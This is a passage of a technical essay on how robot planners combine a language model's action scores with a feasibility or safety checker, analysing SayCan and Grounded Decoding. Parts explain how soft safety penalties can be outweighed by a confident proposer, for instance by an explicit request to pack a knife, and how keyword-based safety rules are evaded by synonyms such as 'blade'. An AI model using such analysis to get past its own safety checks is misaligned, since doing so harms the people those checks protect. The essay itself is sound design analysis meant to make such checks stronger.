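# Soft scores and hard vetoes when a language model proposes actions and another component checks them

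## Two judgments of one action, and two ways to combine them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a request ("bring me the coffee") and a list of actions a robot can perform, it can score each action by how likely the action's description is to follow the request. Since 2022, robotics researchers have used these scores to choose what a robot does next, and developers of software agents use language models in much the same way to choose tool calls and commands. The language model is the *proposer*, which suggests or ranks possible actions. Many designs add a *checker*, a second learned or formal component that judges whether the robot is able, or allowed, to carry out a proposed action.

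The proposer works mainly from the wording of the request and from what people have written about kitchens and coffee, while the checker works from the state of this particular kitchen. Usually both favour the same action, and how a designer combines their judgments makes little difference. When they disagree sharply, the combination rule determines which component prevails. It therefore also determines the system's *effective objective*, the goal that its actual choices serve, which may differ from the goal the user gave it.

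### Why proposals need checking

A language model can give sensible advice that a particular robot cannot use. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, the system that brought the multiplication of the two scores into robotics, and gives the example of a spilled drink. A language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if the room doesn't have one or the robot cannot operate it.

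Describing the room to the model does not prevent this. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) removed the objects that a household task required and listed the remaining ones in the prompt, so the right response was to produce no plan. When told to turn on a missing washing machine, models turned on the shower. In one of the two simulated environments, with every required object missing, a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 named objects in its goals that did not exist 57.1% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

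Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and language models have become much better at planning since. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 formally specified planning tasks, while the best conventional planning program they ran solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. But the researchers still checked every plan with a validation program and discarded the failures, because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. Their tasks also came with a complete written description of the world, unlike tasks in a kitchen.

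Even the newest models perform unevenly on household tasks. In *ALFWorld*, a simulated household, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2 of 5 tasks that involve placing two objects, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 1, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 4. Five tasks is a very small sample, and a failure may come from clumsy execution of a good proposal. But a checker that estimates the chance of success has to account for clumsy execution as much as for impossible actions.

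Chakraborty and colleagues tried having a language model correct itself with feedback, but the rate of invented objects stayed high when the task contradicted the scene. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) reports errors in both directions among the 12 lowest-scoring cases it examines. Some plans overlooked that a storage box was too small for its contents, while in two cases the model declared a feasible instruction impossible. *CWM* (2026) argues that an agent with no filter wastes steps on impossible interactions and risks failures that it cannot undo.

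### What a checker can be

A *value function*, learned by trial and error, estimates the total reward a robot can expect from its present state. If the reward is 1 for completing an action and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, it estimates the probability that the action will succeed if the robot tries it now. This estimate is the *affordance score*.

A *precondition test* relies on rules that people have written. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard notation for listing what must hold before each action and what the action changes. Picking up a cup, for example, might require an empty hand and a cup within reach. The test compares these requirements with the current state. The plan checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) does this for each action in turn, then confirms that the final state meets the goal. The survey *Physical AI* (2026)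 notes that the guarantees of symbolic planning depend on manually specified actions, conditions and geometric models. If the rules overstate the arm's reach by ten centimetres, the test will pass attempts to pick up cups that the arm cannot touch.

A *temporal-logic monitor* checks the order of events, so an action that is harmless by itself can be a violation because of what came before it. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe a sequence of states. One example in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) is G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which means that in every state, an agent that has not authenticated does not access the data. Another requires a verification step immediately after each tool call. A program can translate a safety formula of this kind into a small state machine. In the construction that *PrefixGuard* (2026)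 uses, the machine enters a "bad" state as soon as the sequence breaks the rule and never leaves it.

The value function returns a number. The precondition test and the monitor, in these forms, return yes or no.

### The two rules, and a cup almost out of reach

Write L(a) for the *language-model score* of an action a, the probability the proposer gives it as the right next step, and C(a) for its affordance score. The *product rule* is:

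choose the action a with the highest L(a) × C(a)

Suppose an action a advances the request with probability L(a) if it succeeds, and never advances it if it fails. The chance that trying a will help is then L(a) × C(a), and the product rule picks the action with the highest chance of helping.

A *hard veto* is a refusal by one component that no score from the other can outweigh:

choose the action a with the highest L(a), among the actions that the checker accepts

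If the checker answers only yes or no and accepts at least one action, the two formulas pick the same action. With yes written as 1 and no as 0, multiplying by C(a) rules out every action the checker rejects, as a veto would. The formulas can differ when the checker gives scores between 0 and 1, because a veto then requires the designer to choose a threshold.

Take a request for coffee when the cup stands almost out of reach. All the scores below are illustrative.

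| Action | Language-model score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the coffee | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Pick up the water | 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.0135 |
| Stop | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |

Under the product rule, the arm goes after the coffee, and it will fail about nineteen times in twenty. This choice is correct under the rule because a 4.9% chance of doing what the user wanted is higher than a 1.35% chance, and the calculation includes no penalty for knocking over a cup. In effect, the rule maximizes the chance of progress on the next move without penalizing failed attempts.

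Suppose the checker now vetoes every action that scores below 0.2, except stopping, which is always available. The coffee drops out. Of the two remaining actions, water has the higher language-model score, so the robot brings water that nobody asked for. If the program rescales the remaining scores to add up to 1, water gets 0.75, which looks like a fairly confident choice in the log. The system now pursues the feasible action that seems closest to the request, even when none seems close. Substituting the shower for the washing machine was a similar error, although the language model made that one without any veto.

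A designer can keep the threshold and change what happens after a rejection. When the checker rejects the proposer's top-scoring action, the robot stops and tells the user that the coffee is out of reach, instead of making an attempt that will probably fail or bringing water. The user can then decide what to do next.

A veto only rules an action out, so the effective objective depends heavily on what the system does next. Another common follow-up is *re-prompting*, which sends the refusal back to the language model for a new proposal. Re-prompting can also trap the system in an indefinite loop before the robot has moved. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes this happening when a planner works only from logical descriptions and keeps producing sequences that the motion planner rejects on geometric grounds.

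### When the product rule overrides the checker

The product rule prefers action A to action B when L(A) × C(A) is greater than L(B) × C(B). If none of the four scores is zero, dividing both sides by L(B) × C(A) gives the condition for a sharp disagreement:

L(A) / L(B) > C(B) / C(A)

The left side is how many times higher the proposer scores A than B, and the right side is how many times higher the checker scores B than A. For coffee (A) against water (B), the proposer's ratio is 0.98 / 0.015, or about 65, and the checker's is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. The proposer's ratio is larger, so the robot chooses the coffee. With the other scores unchanged, it would choose the water only if the coffee's affordance score fell below about 0.014. A veto threshold of 0.2 is about fourteen times higher, and the two rules disagree about the coffee when its affordance score is between those two values.

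This condition compares the two components' score ratios for the two actions in dispute. It doesn't measure which component is more reliable, and the one whose scores span the wider range usually prevails. In the example, the proposer's scores run from 0.005 to 0.98, a factor of 196, and the checker's from 0.05 to 0.90, a factor of 18. A checker confined to that range cannot reverse a preference stronger than 18 to 1, however good its evidence. The component with the narrower range can still prevail when the other scores the two actions similarly. If the proposer had scored coffee at 0.50 and water at 0.45, its ratio would be about 1.1 and the checker would decide.

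The language model's scores probably have the wider range. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word pieces (tokens), so small preferences multiply. A factor of 4 on each of three tokens becomes a factor of 64. Later training widens the gaps between scores further. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama models before and after alignment tuning, the training that makes a model follow instructions helpfully and safely. Tuning cut that number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. They studied freely generated text, so applying the result to a fixed list of robot actions is a plausible inference. A learned checker's scores can vary much less. Before Ahn and colleagues rescaled them, SayCan's estimates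 for picking up objects ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, a ratio of only 2.5.

Range stops mattering when a score is exactly zero, because the product is then zero whatever the other score is. Either component therefore has a hard veto under the product rule. Statisticians know this property from the *product of experts*, a model that multiplies several probability estimates. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) notes that any single expert in such a model can make an event arbitrarily unlikely or even impossible. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explicitly contrasts this with averaging, which gives no single component that power. Suppose the coffee were impossible, with an affordance score of 0. The plain average of its two scores would be 0.49, against about 0.46 for the water, so a robot that averaged would still reach for the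 coffee.

In practice, the proposer can rarely veto an action by giving it a probability of zero. Language models normally compute their probabilities with a *softmax*, a formula built from exponentials, and an exponential is never zero. An exact zero therefore requires a further step, such as rounding or a *mask*, which is a hard veto that removes options before one is chosen.

*Semantic-Geometric Task Representations for Bimanual Manipulation from Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a planner for a two-armed robot that combines soft scores with hard vetoes. Its proposer is a task model learned from human demonstrations, not a language model, but the arithmetic is the same. A precondition mask first zeroes impossible choices, such as grasping an object the robot already holds. The planner then multiplies the task model's probability by a score for how well the predicted motion fits a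 known movement. If the highest-scoring action would take the robot outside its workspace, a final check rejects it and queries the planner again.

### Shifting authority with an exponent

A designer who finds the proposer too dominant can raise its score to a power α before multiplying, so that the rule maximises L(a)^α × C(a). This raises the proposer's ratio of 65 to the same power. At α = 0.5 the ratio falls to about 8, below the checker's 18, and the robot picks up the water. The choice switches at α ≈ 0.69. At α = 0 only the checker's score matters, while at very large α the proposer's score determines the choice among actions the checker scores above zero. Statisticians use such exponents as weights in the *logarithmic opinion pool*, a weighted geometric mean of several estimates, and *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) notes that setting every weight to 1 gives the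 product of experts.

The exponent is the inverse of *sampling temperature*, a setting that most users of language models have met. A high temperature spreads the model's probability more evenly, and a low one concentrates it. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives the scaled log-probability at temperature T as log p(x)/T minus a constant, which amounts to raising p(x) to the power 1/T and rescaling. The rescaling is the same for every action, so it cannot change which one wins. A power of 0.5 is therefore a temperature of 2, and in the example any temperature above about 1.45 lets the checker decide the winner.

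This is easy to miss, because temperature never changes which action has the highest language-model score. At a temperature of 2, the coffee still has about 84% of the proposer's probability, but its lead is smaller, and the product rule's choice depends on the size of that lead.

Language models usually apply temperature one token at a time, and Shih and colleagues show that this differs from scaling the probability of a whole action. In their example, a model gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, with 0.1 left for irrelevant answers. Scaling whole actions at a low temperature keeps the three equally likely. Scaling token by token favours the two that begin with "tap", because that first word has a combined probability of 0.6. The coffee and water actions avoid this problem if each drink's name is a single token, since their descriptions differ only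 there. "Stop" does not share their opening words, so its probability relative to theirs could shift.

With a hard veto, the best accepted action is the same at any temperature, because raising every language-model score to the same positive power doesn't change their order. The balance between the two judgments depends instead on the threshold. If it is lowered from 0.2 to 0.05, the robot reaches for the coffee again.

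## SayCan: multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

SayCan applies the product rule to a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. Researchers at Google and Alphabet's Everyday Robots division released it in April 2022. That August they published an improved version that used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, as its proposer. PaLM is long outdated, so the success rates below reflect 2022 models, but the 2026 planner for a two-armed robot still multiplies two scores.

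### One skill at a time until "done"

Each skill on SayCan's list has a controller that moves the robot, a short text label such as "pick up the sponge", and a function that supplies the affordance score. Ahn and colleagues prepared 551 skills but planned only with the dependable ones. At first, these were skills for going to a place or object, picking something up and putting it down.

1. It places the request in a prompt, after 17 worked examples of requests and numbered plans.
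2. The language model scores every label on the list as the next step of the plan. It writes nothing itself, and the program reads off the probability of each label.
3. The affordance functions score the same skills from the robot's present state.
4. The program multiplies the two scores for each skill and selects the highest product.
5. The robot executes that skill.
6. The program adds the skill's label to the plan in the prompt and returns to step 2. "Done" is one of the labels, and the run ends when it wins.

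For the coke, the plan comes out as finding the can, picking it up, bringing it to the user, putting it down and finishing.

Scoring labels from a list keeps the vacuum cleaner out of the plan, because an action missing from the list cannot be chosen. The list is therefore a mask that applies before either component scores anything.

Ahn and colleagues warn that wording can distort a skill's score, for example when its label is misspelled or has "a" where "an" belongs. The worked examples also affect how often the plans are correct. In a text-only simulation with 50 instructions and no examples, 10% of plans were correct and ended with "done". About half were correct if the ending was ignored. With all 17 examples, 88% were correct by either measure.

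### What the multiplication assumes

Written out in full, the chance that a skill makes progress on the request is:

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress if it succeeds) + P(failure) × P(progress if it fails)

Ahn and colleagues reduce this to C(a) × L(a) by assuming that a successful skill makes progress with probability L(a) and that a failed one makes none.

The first assumption treats the probability of a text as the probability that an action is useful. The two differ when several actions would serve equally well, because their labels must split the probability between them. Suppose a user asks for a soda, and a coke and a pepsi are both placed where a grasp works one time in five. The language model gives a score of 0.45 to picking up each can and 0.10 to picking up a sponge, which the robot is certain to grasp. The products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.10, so the robot takes the sponge. If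 only the coke were there, with a language-model score of 0.90, its product would be 0.18 and the robot would try to pick it up.

Because of the second assumption, the rule doesn't penalize failed attempts. A sealed can and a full paper cup with the same two scores get the same product, even though fumbling the cup would spill coffee on the counter. A designer could change the rule to subtract a penalty for failure.

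The formula also has no term for harm done by a skill that succeeds, so a higher chance of success raises the product even if that success would cause harm.

The SayCan team did consider harm when it trained the controllers by imitation. Human raters marked recorded episodes in which the robot collided with something or disturbed irrelevant objects, and the team excluded those episodes from the training data. This affects how the arm moves, but not which skill the system selects.

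### Where the product turns into a veto

The outputs of SayCan's value functions needed adjusting before they could serve as probabilities. For picking up objects, the raw value v generally had a minimum when the skill was impossible and a maximum when it succeeded, and Ahn and colleagues set these at 0.2 and 0.5. They rescaled it:

C = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2)

They then clamped the result, so that anything negative becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

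A raw value of 0.21 gives an affordance score of 0.033. A skill with that score can still be chosen over one with an affordance score of 1, but only if its language-model score is more than 30 times as high. A raw value of 0.19 gives an affordance score of zero, which no language-model score can outweigh. A difference of 0.02 in a neural network's output can therefore turn a soft penalty into a hard veto.

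In the coffee example, the affordance score of 0.05 corresponds to a raw value of 0.215, and the robot reaches for the coffee. It switches to the water when the raw value drops below about 0.204. At 0.2, the robot cannot choose the coffee, however clearly the user asked for it.

Clamping also makes the checker's mistakes absolute. If the network outputs 0.19 for a can the robot could have grasped, the result is a *false veto*, the refusal of a possible and permitted action. If it outputs 0.5 for a can out of reach, the result is a *false pass*, the acceptance of an impossible or forbidden action, and the can gets the highest possible score.

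Rescaling also gives the checker a much wider range. A raw value of 0.5 is only 2.4 times a raw value of 0.21, but after rescaling it is 30 times as large. When the two components favour different actions, the product rule selects the action favoured by the larger ratio, so much of the checker's influence on the choice comes from the constants 0.2 and 0.5. On the project's website, Ahn and colleagues show a case where the checker's scores changed the choice. PaLM favoured picking up a sponge before the robot could do so, and the affordance scores led the robot to find a sponge first.

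The team chose the constants empirically and called the adjustment *calibration*. Strictly, calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and stretching a scale between two end points does not ensure that skills scored at 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. The affordance score for picking also estimated the success of a controller that the robot did not use. The value functions came from reinforcement learning in simulation, while the robot's picking movements came from a separate controller that imitated human operators, which the team used because it succeeded more often.

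Other skills had no learned checker. Ahn and colleagues scored going to a place or object as (100 − d) / 100, where d is the distance in metres, so a destination 10 metres away scores 0.9. If everything in the kitchen is within 10 metres, the scores for any two destinations differ by a factor of at most about 1.11, so in practice the language model determines the destination.

Putting an object down always has an affordance score of 1.0, because the researchers found that the language model could infer from the plan that putting down comes after picking up. With this constant, the skill's combined score depends only on the language model. Elsewhere, the same appendix describes an affordance based on the state of the gripper, which is hard to reconcile with a constant.

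"Done" has an affordance score of 0.1. The stated purpose was to let the process end when no skill is feasible, but putting something down has a fixed score of 1.0, so at least one other skill always has a product above zero. "Done" therefore needs a language-model score more than ten times that of putting something down. Its low affordance score is useful when the language model tends to stop too early. In one published run, the affordance scores kept the robot from stopping after it delivered the first of two sodas. But the low score also makes stopping harder when that is the sensible response to an impossible request.

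A hand-written rule caps the affordance score of a skill that the robot has already completed, such as driving to the table it is standing at. The appendix gives no number for the cap, but it states that the robot should not repeat such a skill, so the cap probably works as a veto.

| Skill | Affordance score | Who prevails in a sharp disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, raw value 0.2 or lower | 0 | The checker, always |
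| Pick up, raw value above 0.2 | Above 0, up to 1 | The component with the larger score ratio |
| Go to a place or object | Falls by 0.01 per metre | The language model, in a room-sized space |
| Put down | 1.0 | The language model |
| Done | 0.1 | The language model, if it favours stopping strongly enough |
| Skill already completed | Capped | The hand-written rule |

### Results in the kitchen

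Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a real office kitchen and in a mock kitchen built to mirror it, with 15 objects and five locations. Three people judged whether each plan would fulfil the instruction and whether the robot then fulfilled it. At least two of them had to agree for a plan or execution to count as successful. In the mock kitchen, 84% of the plans were correct and 74% of the executions succeeded. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

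The researchers then removed the affordance scores and let the highest language-model score win. They also tried letting PaLM write a plan freely and matching each line to the skill with the most similar text. The shares of correct plans were:

| Type of instruction | Number | SayCan | Language-model score only | Freely written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
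| Abstract nouns ("a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Structured language | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Embodiment | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

SayCan planned 17 more instructions correctly than the language-model score did alone, and five of the 17 came from the small embodiment group. The instructions in this group start the robot in different situations. For example, it may be asked to put a coke can on the far counter while it stands with the user, at the table, or at the table with the can already in its gripper. The right first step depends on the robot's situation, which the request doesn't describe. PaLM received only text, so the affordance scores carried information that it lacked. But the size of the gain in this group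 is very uncertain, because SayCan planned only seven of its instructions correctly (64%) and the language-model score alone planned two (18%).

Structured instructions spell out the steps, as in "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". The affordance scores added nothing on these instructions, because the language model needed little help to turn them into plans, and its freely written plans were all correct.

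Ichter and Hausman (2022) write in *Towards Helpful Robots* that grounding the language model in this way nearly halves its errors. That is true compared with using the language-model score alone, as errors fall from 33% to 16%. Compared with the freely written plans, which had a 26% error rate, the reduction is closer to two fifths. The second comparison seems fairer to the language model, since there is little reason to make it score labels without a checker.

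Affordance scores also helped less when the language model proposing actions was stronger. Ichter and Hausman report that the scores raised the share of correct plans from 38% to 70% with FLAN, a smaller language model, and from 67% to 84% with PaLM. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the embodiment group is an exception, because SayCan got 64% of it right with either model. Ahn and colleagues attribute the failures in that group mostly to wrong affordance scores, which a better language model cannot correct.

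Overall, Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. If those shares refer to the 16 failed plans in the mock kitchen, the language model caused about ten failures and the affordances about six. On long tasks, the language model mostly failed by stopping early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. It also handled negation poorly. If a user asks for a snack that isn't an apple and the language model still favours the apple, the affordance score doesn't correct the mistake, because an apple is easy to pick up and so scores high. Negation went better when the model first wrote a sentence explaining what the user wanted, then scored the skills with that sentence in the prompt. Ahn and colleagues show a few successful runs of this method but give no success rate.

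The gap between planning and execution is also evidence about the checker, since its scores were supposed to estimate the chance of success. On structured instructions in the real kitchen, 93% of the plans were correct, but only 47% of the executions succeeded. When the team later added drawer skills, it used a simple test that counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. In 21 trials, all the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them, mostly because it failed to open the drawer far enough or close it fully. Each of those tasks chains several skills, so the success rate for a single skill must have been higher than 33%, though still well below 100%.

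### After a skill fails

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high value. This is because, after the robot executes a skill, the algorithm adds the skill's label to the plan without testing whether the skill worked.

Suppose the gripper misses the coke can. The prompt now lists picking up the can as a completed step, so the natural next step is to bring it to the user. The affordance score for picking up the can may still be high, but that matters only if the language model gives a repeated step a substantial score. If the user is 10 metres away, the affordance score for going there is 0.9. Once the robot arrives, the affordance score for putting the can down is 1.0. With the published constants, the robot could therefore go to the user without the can and still declare the task done.

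So a failure does matter in SayCan, even when nothing spills, because it leaves a false record in the prompt. The derivation considers one step at a time and leaves this out. Ahn and colleagues suggest prompting the language model for a correction, and they point to *Inner Monologue*, a follow-up system by Huang and colleagues that updates the prompt with reports from success detectors, scene descriptions or people.

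### What can be done and what should be done

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, accepted in 2022 that SayCan checks whether an action is feasible, but objected that it does not check whether the robot should do it. A robot told to put the cat in the dishwasher may well be able to do so. A user might also say "put it in the dishwasher" and mean a plate, while the language model interprets "it" as the cat.

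In both cases the two scores are high, and so is their product. A more accurate affordance score would not help, and a more skilful robot would make things worse, because a better chance of getting the cat into the dishwasher raises the product.

Marcus also argued that success about 75% of the time is nowhere near enough for a home robot, and gave the example of lifting a grandfather into bed. The problem here is that the product rule gives no weight to the harm a failure would cause. An affordance score of 0.75 counts as good whether the robot is lifting a man or a bag of chips.

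Google put safety protections outside the formula. In *Making robots more helpful with language*, Vanhoucke (2022) lists emergency stops, limits on force and "algorithmic protections", and states that the system can use only commands that are safe for a robot to perform. Google Research's online demonstration, *PaLM-SayCan*, mentions the same restriction and several layers of safety hardware. Ichter and Hausman count the fixed list as a safety benefit because the language model can choose only from responses that people selected beforehand.

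This is a good answer for the kitchen in the experiment, because the list contained no cat and no dishwasher, and people could read through all of it. But a list of safe skills doesn't guarantee a safe plan, and neither do force limits. Picking up a water bottle, going to the trash can and putting the bottle down are each harmless, but together they throw away someone's drink if the language model has misread the request.

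Checking the combinations by hand also gets harder as the list grows. Fifteen objects and five locations give 75 possible placements. A home with, say, 500 objects and 50 locations would give 25,000, and whether each is acceptable could depend on who is at home. Marcus's objection is much stronger against a general household robot than against the system Google tested.

### Language-model probabilities today

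SayCan needs the language model's probability for each label the program supplies, even one the model would not have written itself. Google's researchers could get these probabilities from their own model, and the public tabletop version of SayCan got them from GPT-3. Developers would have trouble getting them from many recent commercial models. It is unclear how many robots built in 2025 and 2026 still rank a fixed list of skills this way.

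Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, lists log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) as unsupported. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor reproduces an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. However, a developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got log-probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when the answer also had to follow a fixed data format. The forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although the older 2.5 Flash does. Most of this comes from individual users, and interfaces change quickly, so a developer would have to test the model in question.

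Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a safer choice. According to AWS's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock* (2025), customers who import models such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen into Amazon's Bedrock service can get log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt as well as in the generated text. SayCan needs the prompt log-probabilities so that the program can write each label into the prompt and read off its score.

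An interface that returns only some of the probabilities can turn the proposer's soft score into a hard veto. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, notes that OpenAI's interface shows only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, from a vocabulary of more than 200,000. A program could number the skills and read the probabilities of the numbers, but a skill outside the top 20 would have no score. If the program records the missing score as zero, it rules the skill out, even though the softmax gave it a probability above zero.

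Repeated sampling has the same defect. Suppose a program samples the next action from the language model 100 times and uses the frequencies as scores. In the coffee example, picking up the water has a probability of 0.015, so it has about a 22% chance of never being sampled. If that happens, its score is zero, and the robot will not pick up the water even if the checker has vetoed the coffee.

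## Grounded Decoding: a safety rule written as a very small factor

SayCan multiplies its two scores once for each skill on a fixed list. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) multiplies scores at every token as the language model writes the robot's next command, so the robot can receive commands that nobody listed in advance. The program multiplies the model's probability for each token by one or more *grounding scores*, which measure how well the unfinished command fits the robot's surroundings. A grounding score can also represent a user's taste or a safety rule instead of feasibility. The paper presents its safety rule as a hard constraint but implements it as a finite penalty.

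### The product at each word

Write w₁…w_N for the tokens of a command, s for the state of the robot and its surroundings, and ℓ for the user's instruction. The method looks for the command with the highest value of:

p(w₁…w_N | s, ℓ) ∝ the product over n of p_LM(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁, ℓ) × p_G(w₁…wₙ | s)

Here p_LM is the language model's probability for the next token and p_G is the grounding score of the command so far. The simplest version, *greedy search*, takes the token with the highest product of the two, adds it to the command and repeats until it reaches an end marker such as a full stop. A separate controller then carries out the command.

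Huang and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule with three assumptions, which they state in a footnote. One is that the state and the instruction are independent. This is doubtful, since people are more likely to ask for a coke when they can see one, but the assumption doesn't affect which command scores highest, because the term it simplifies has the same value for every command.

Grounded Decoding also assumes that the state and the instruction are independent once the command is known, which lets it split one joint judgment into two separate ones. Suppose the command is to pick up the sponge. A spill on the counter makes it more likely that the user asked for cleaning than for tidying, so the state still carries information about the instruction, and the product of the two judgments ignores it.

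Finally, Grounded Decoding assumes that all commands are equally probable before anyone makes a request. Without this assumption, the formula would divide by each command's general probability. Language models favour common phrases over rare ones, so leaving out the division can give "coke" an advantage over "grapefruit soda" that has nothing to do with the request.

### Affordance, preference and safety

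In a simulated tabletop environment, Huang and colleagues multiplied up to three grounding scores.

The affordance score came from CLIPort, the learned controller that also moved the arm. CLIPort takes an image of the table and an unfinished command, and rates every pixel as a place to pick something up or put it down. The affordance score is the highest combined rating. In the published formula these ratings are raw network outputs, so they can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of the affordance scores in the coffee example.

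The preference score is 0.5 if the command names one of two preferred objects, which the researchers picked at random, and 0.1 if it doesn't. This gives a preferred object a five-to-one advantage. If the language model assigns another object six times the probability of a preferred one, and the arm can grasp both equally well, the robot takes the other object, which seems reasonable for a matter of taste.

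Knives and red boxes stood for hazards. Up to a common scaling factor, the safety score is 1 for a command that contains neither "red" nor "knife", and a small positive number ε for a command that contains either. Huang and colleagues introduce the rule "to strictly enforce hard constraints such as safety requirements", but they keep ε above zero so that the joint probability doesn't collapse to zero. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the value of ε.

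Because the rule looks for words, it also depends on how the language model describes things. "Pick up the blade" would wrongly pass, and "Pick up the red block" would be penalized even though the rule was meant for red boxes. Such errors are hard to rule out with an open vocabulary.

### When the hazardous word still wins

A hazardous word still scores highest if the product of its other factors is more than 1/ε times that of the best harmless word. If ε is 0.001, for example, the product must be more than 1,000 times as large.

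Language models can produce ratios far larger than that. Huang and colleagues list the scores of five candidate phrases for one kitchen request. If the language-model scores are natural logarithms, the model rated "grapefruit soda" about 2.2 million times as probable as "grapefruit" and about 390,000 times as probable as "grapefruit Soda".

The penalty was probably large enough for the box-packing tests, because a language model that cannot see the table is unlikely to rate a knife 1,000 times as probable as every snack. But a direct order could overcome it. If the user says "put the knife in the brown box", the model might give "knife" a probability of 0.999 and no other word more than 0.0005. With equal affordance scores, the ratio is about 2,000, and the robot packs the knife. The rule is therefore weakest when someone explicitly asks for the forbidden object, especially if the knife is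 one of the preferred objects, because the factor of five lowers the ratio that the remaining scores must supply from 1,000 to 200.

In effect, the system pursues the most probable feasible command and treats a hazard as a price, which a sufficiently confident proposer can pay.

### When the penalty cancels

Suppose a rule marks both drinks in the coffee example as hazardous. With ε = 0.001, the product for picking up the coffee falls from 0.049 to 0.000049, and for the water from 0.0135 to 0.0000135. The coffee still leads by about 3.6 to one, as it did without the rule.

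If the robot can stop, it does, because the rule doesn't penalize stopping, which now has the highest product of the three, 0.0005. If the program is choosing only between drinks, every option is multiplied by ε, so their ranking doesn't change and the robot reaches for the coffee. A true veto would have left it with no action to take in that case.

Writing a command word by word can take away the option of stopping. In the tabletop tasks, the language model ends a plan by writing "done" instead of a new step. The penalty applies only when an object is named, so it doesn't affect the words "pick up the". Once greedy search has written those words, "done" no longer fits the sentence. If only knives remain on the table, the program must choose between a knife, which has a factor of ε, and an object that isn't there, which has whatever affordance score CLIPort gives it.

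After "knife" enters the command, every continuation gets the same safety score, ε, so the score no longer affects greedy search. The published rule also gives a command with both hazards the same score as a command with one, so putting the knife in a red box gets the same safety score as putting it in a brown one.

Huang and colleagues don't report testing either weakness. In their three tasks with a safety score, the user asks the robot to pack "the objects" or a picnic box, never a knife. They don't compare values of ε or describe a scene where every option is hazardous.

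### Results on the tabletop and in the maze

The language models in these experiments date from 2022, so the success rates are out of date. The tabletop plans came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues ran 20 tasks for 20 episodes each. They compared greedy search with *beam search*, which keeps several unfinished commands as candidates, and with the language model choosing words alone.

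They also tested a two-dimensional maze in which an agent had to find keys, open doors and reach a goal. There, the grounding score was a value function. The success rates were:

| Tasks | Language model only | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, seen tasks | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Letters, unseen tasks | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| Blocks and bowls, seen tasks | 35% | 60% | 77% |
| Blocks and bowls, unseen tasks | 28% | 44% | 50% |
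| Box packing | 11% | 79% | 78% |
| Maze, easy | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, medium | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Maze, hard | 54% | 78% | 88% |

Box packing shows by far the largest gain, but the baseline language model had no access to the safety and preference rules, which applied only during evaluation. Its prompt even contained worked examples that put a knife in the brown box, a knife in the picnic box, and a strawberry in a red box. The rise from 11% to 79% therefore partly measures the benefit of having access to the rules. A baseline with the rules in its prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

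The penalty did work against those examples. On the three tasks with a safety score, greedy search succeeded in 55 of 60 episodes and the language model alone in 6. On the fourth packing task, which had only a preference, greedy search succeeded in 40% of episodes and the language model alone in 15%.

### The kitchen and the cost in tokens

In a real kitchen, Huang and colleagues used SayCan's robot and skills with a different grounding score. A vision model searched the camera image for each object the language model might name, and its confidence was the score. The score only indicates whether an object is visible, and the researchers assumed that everything the task needed was in view.

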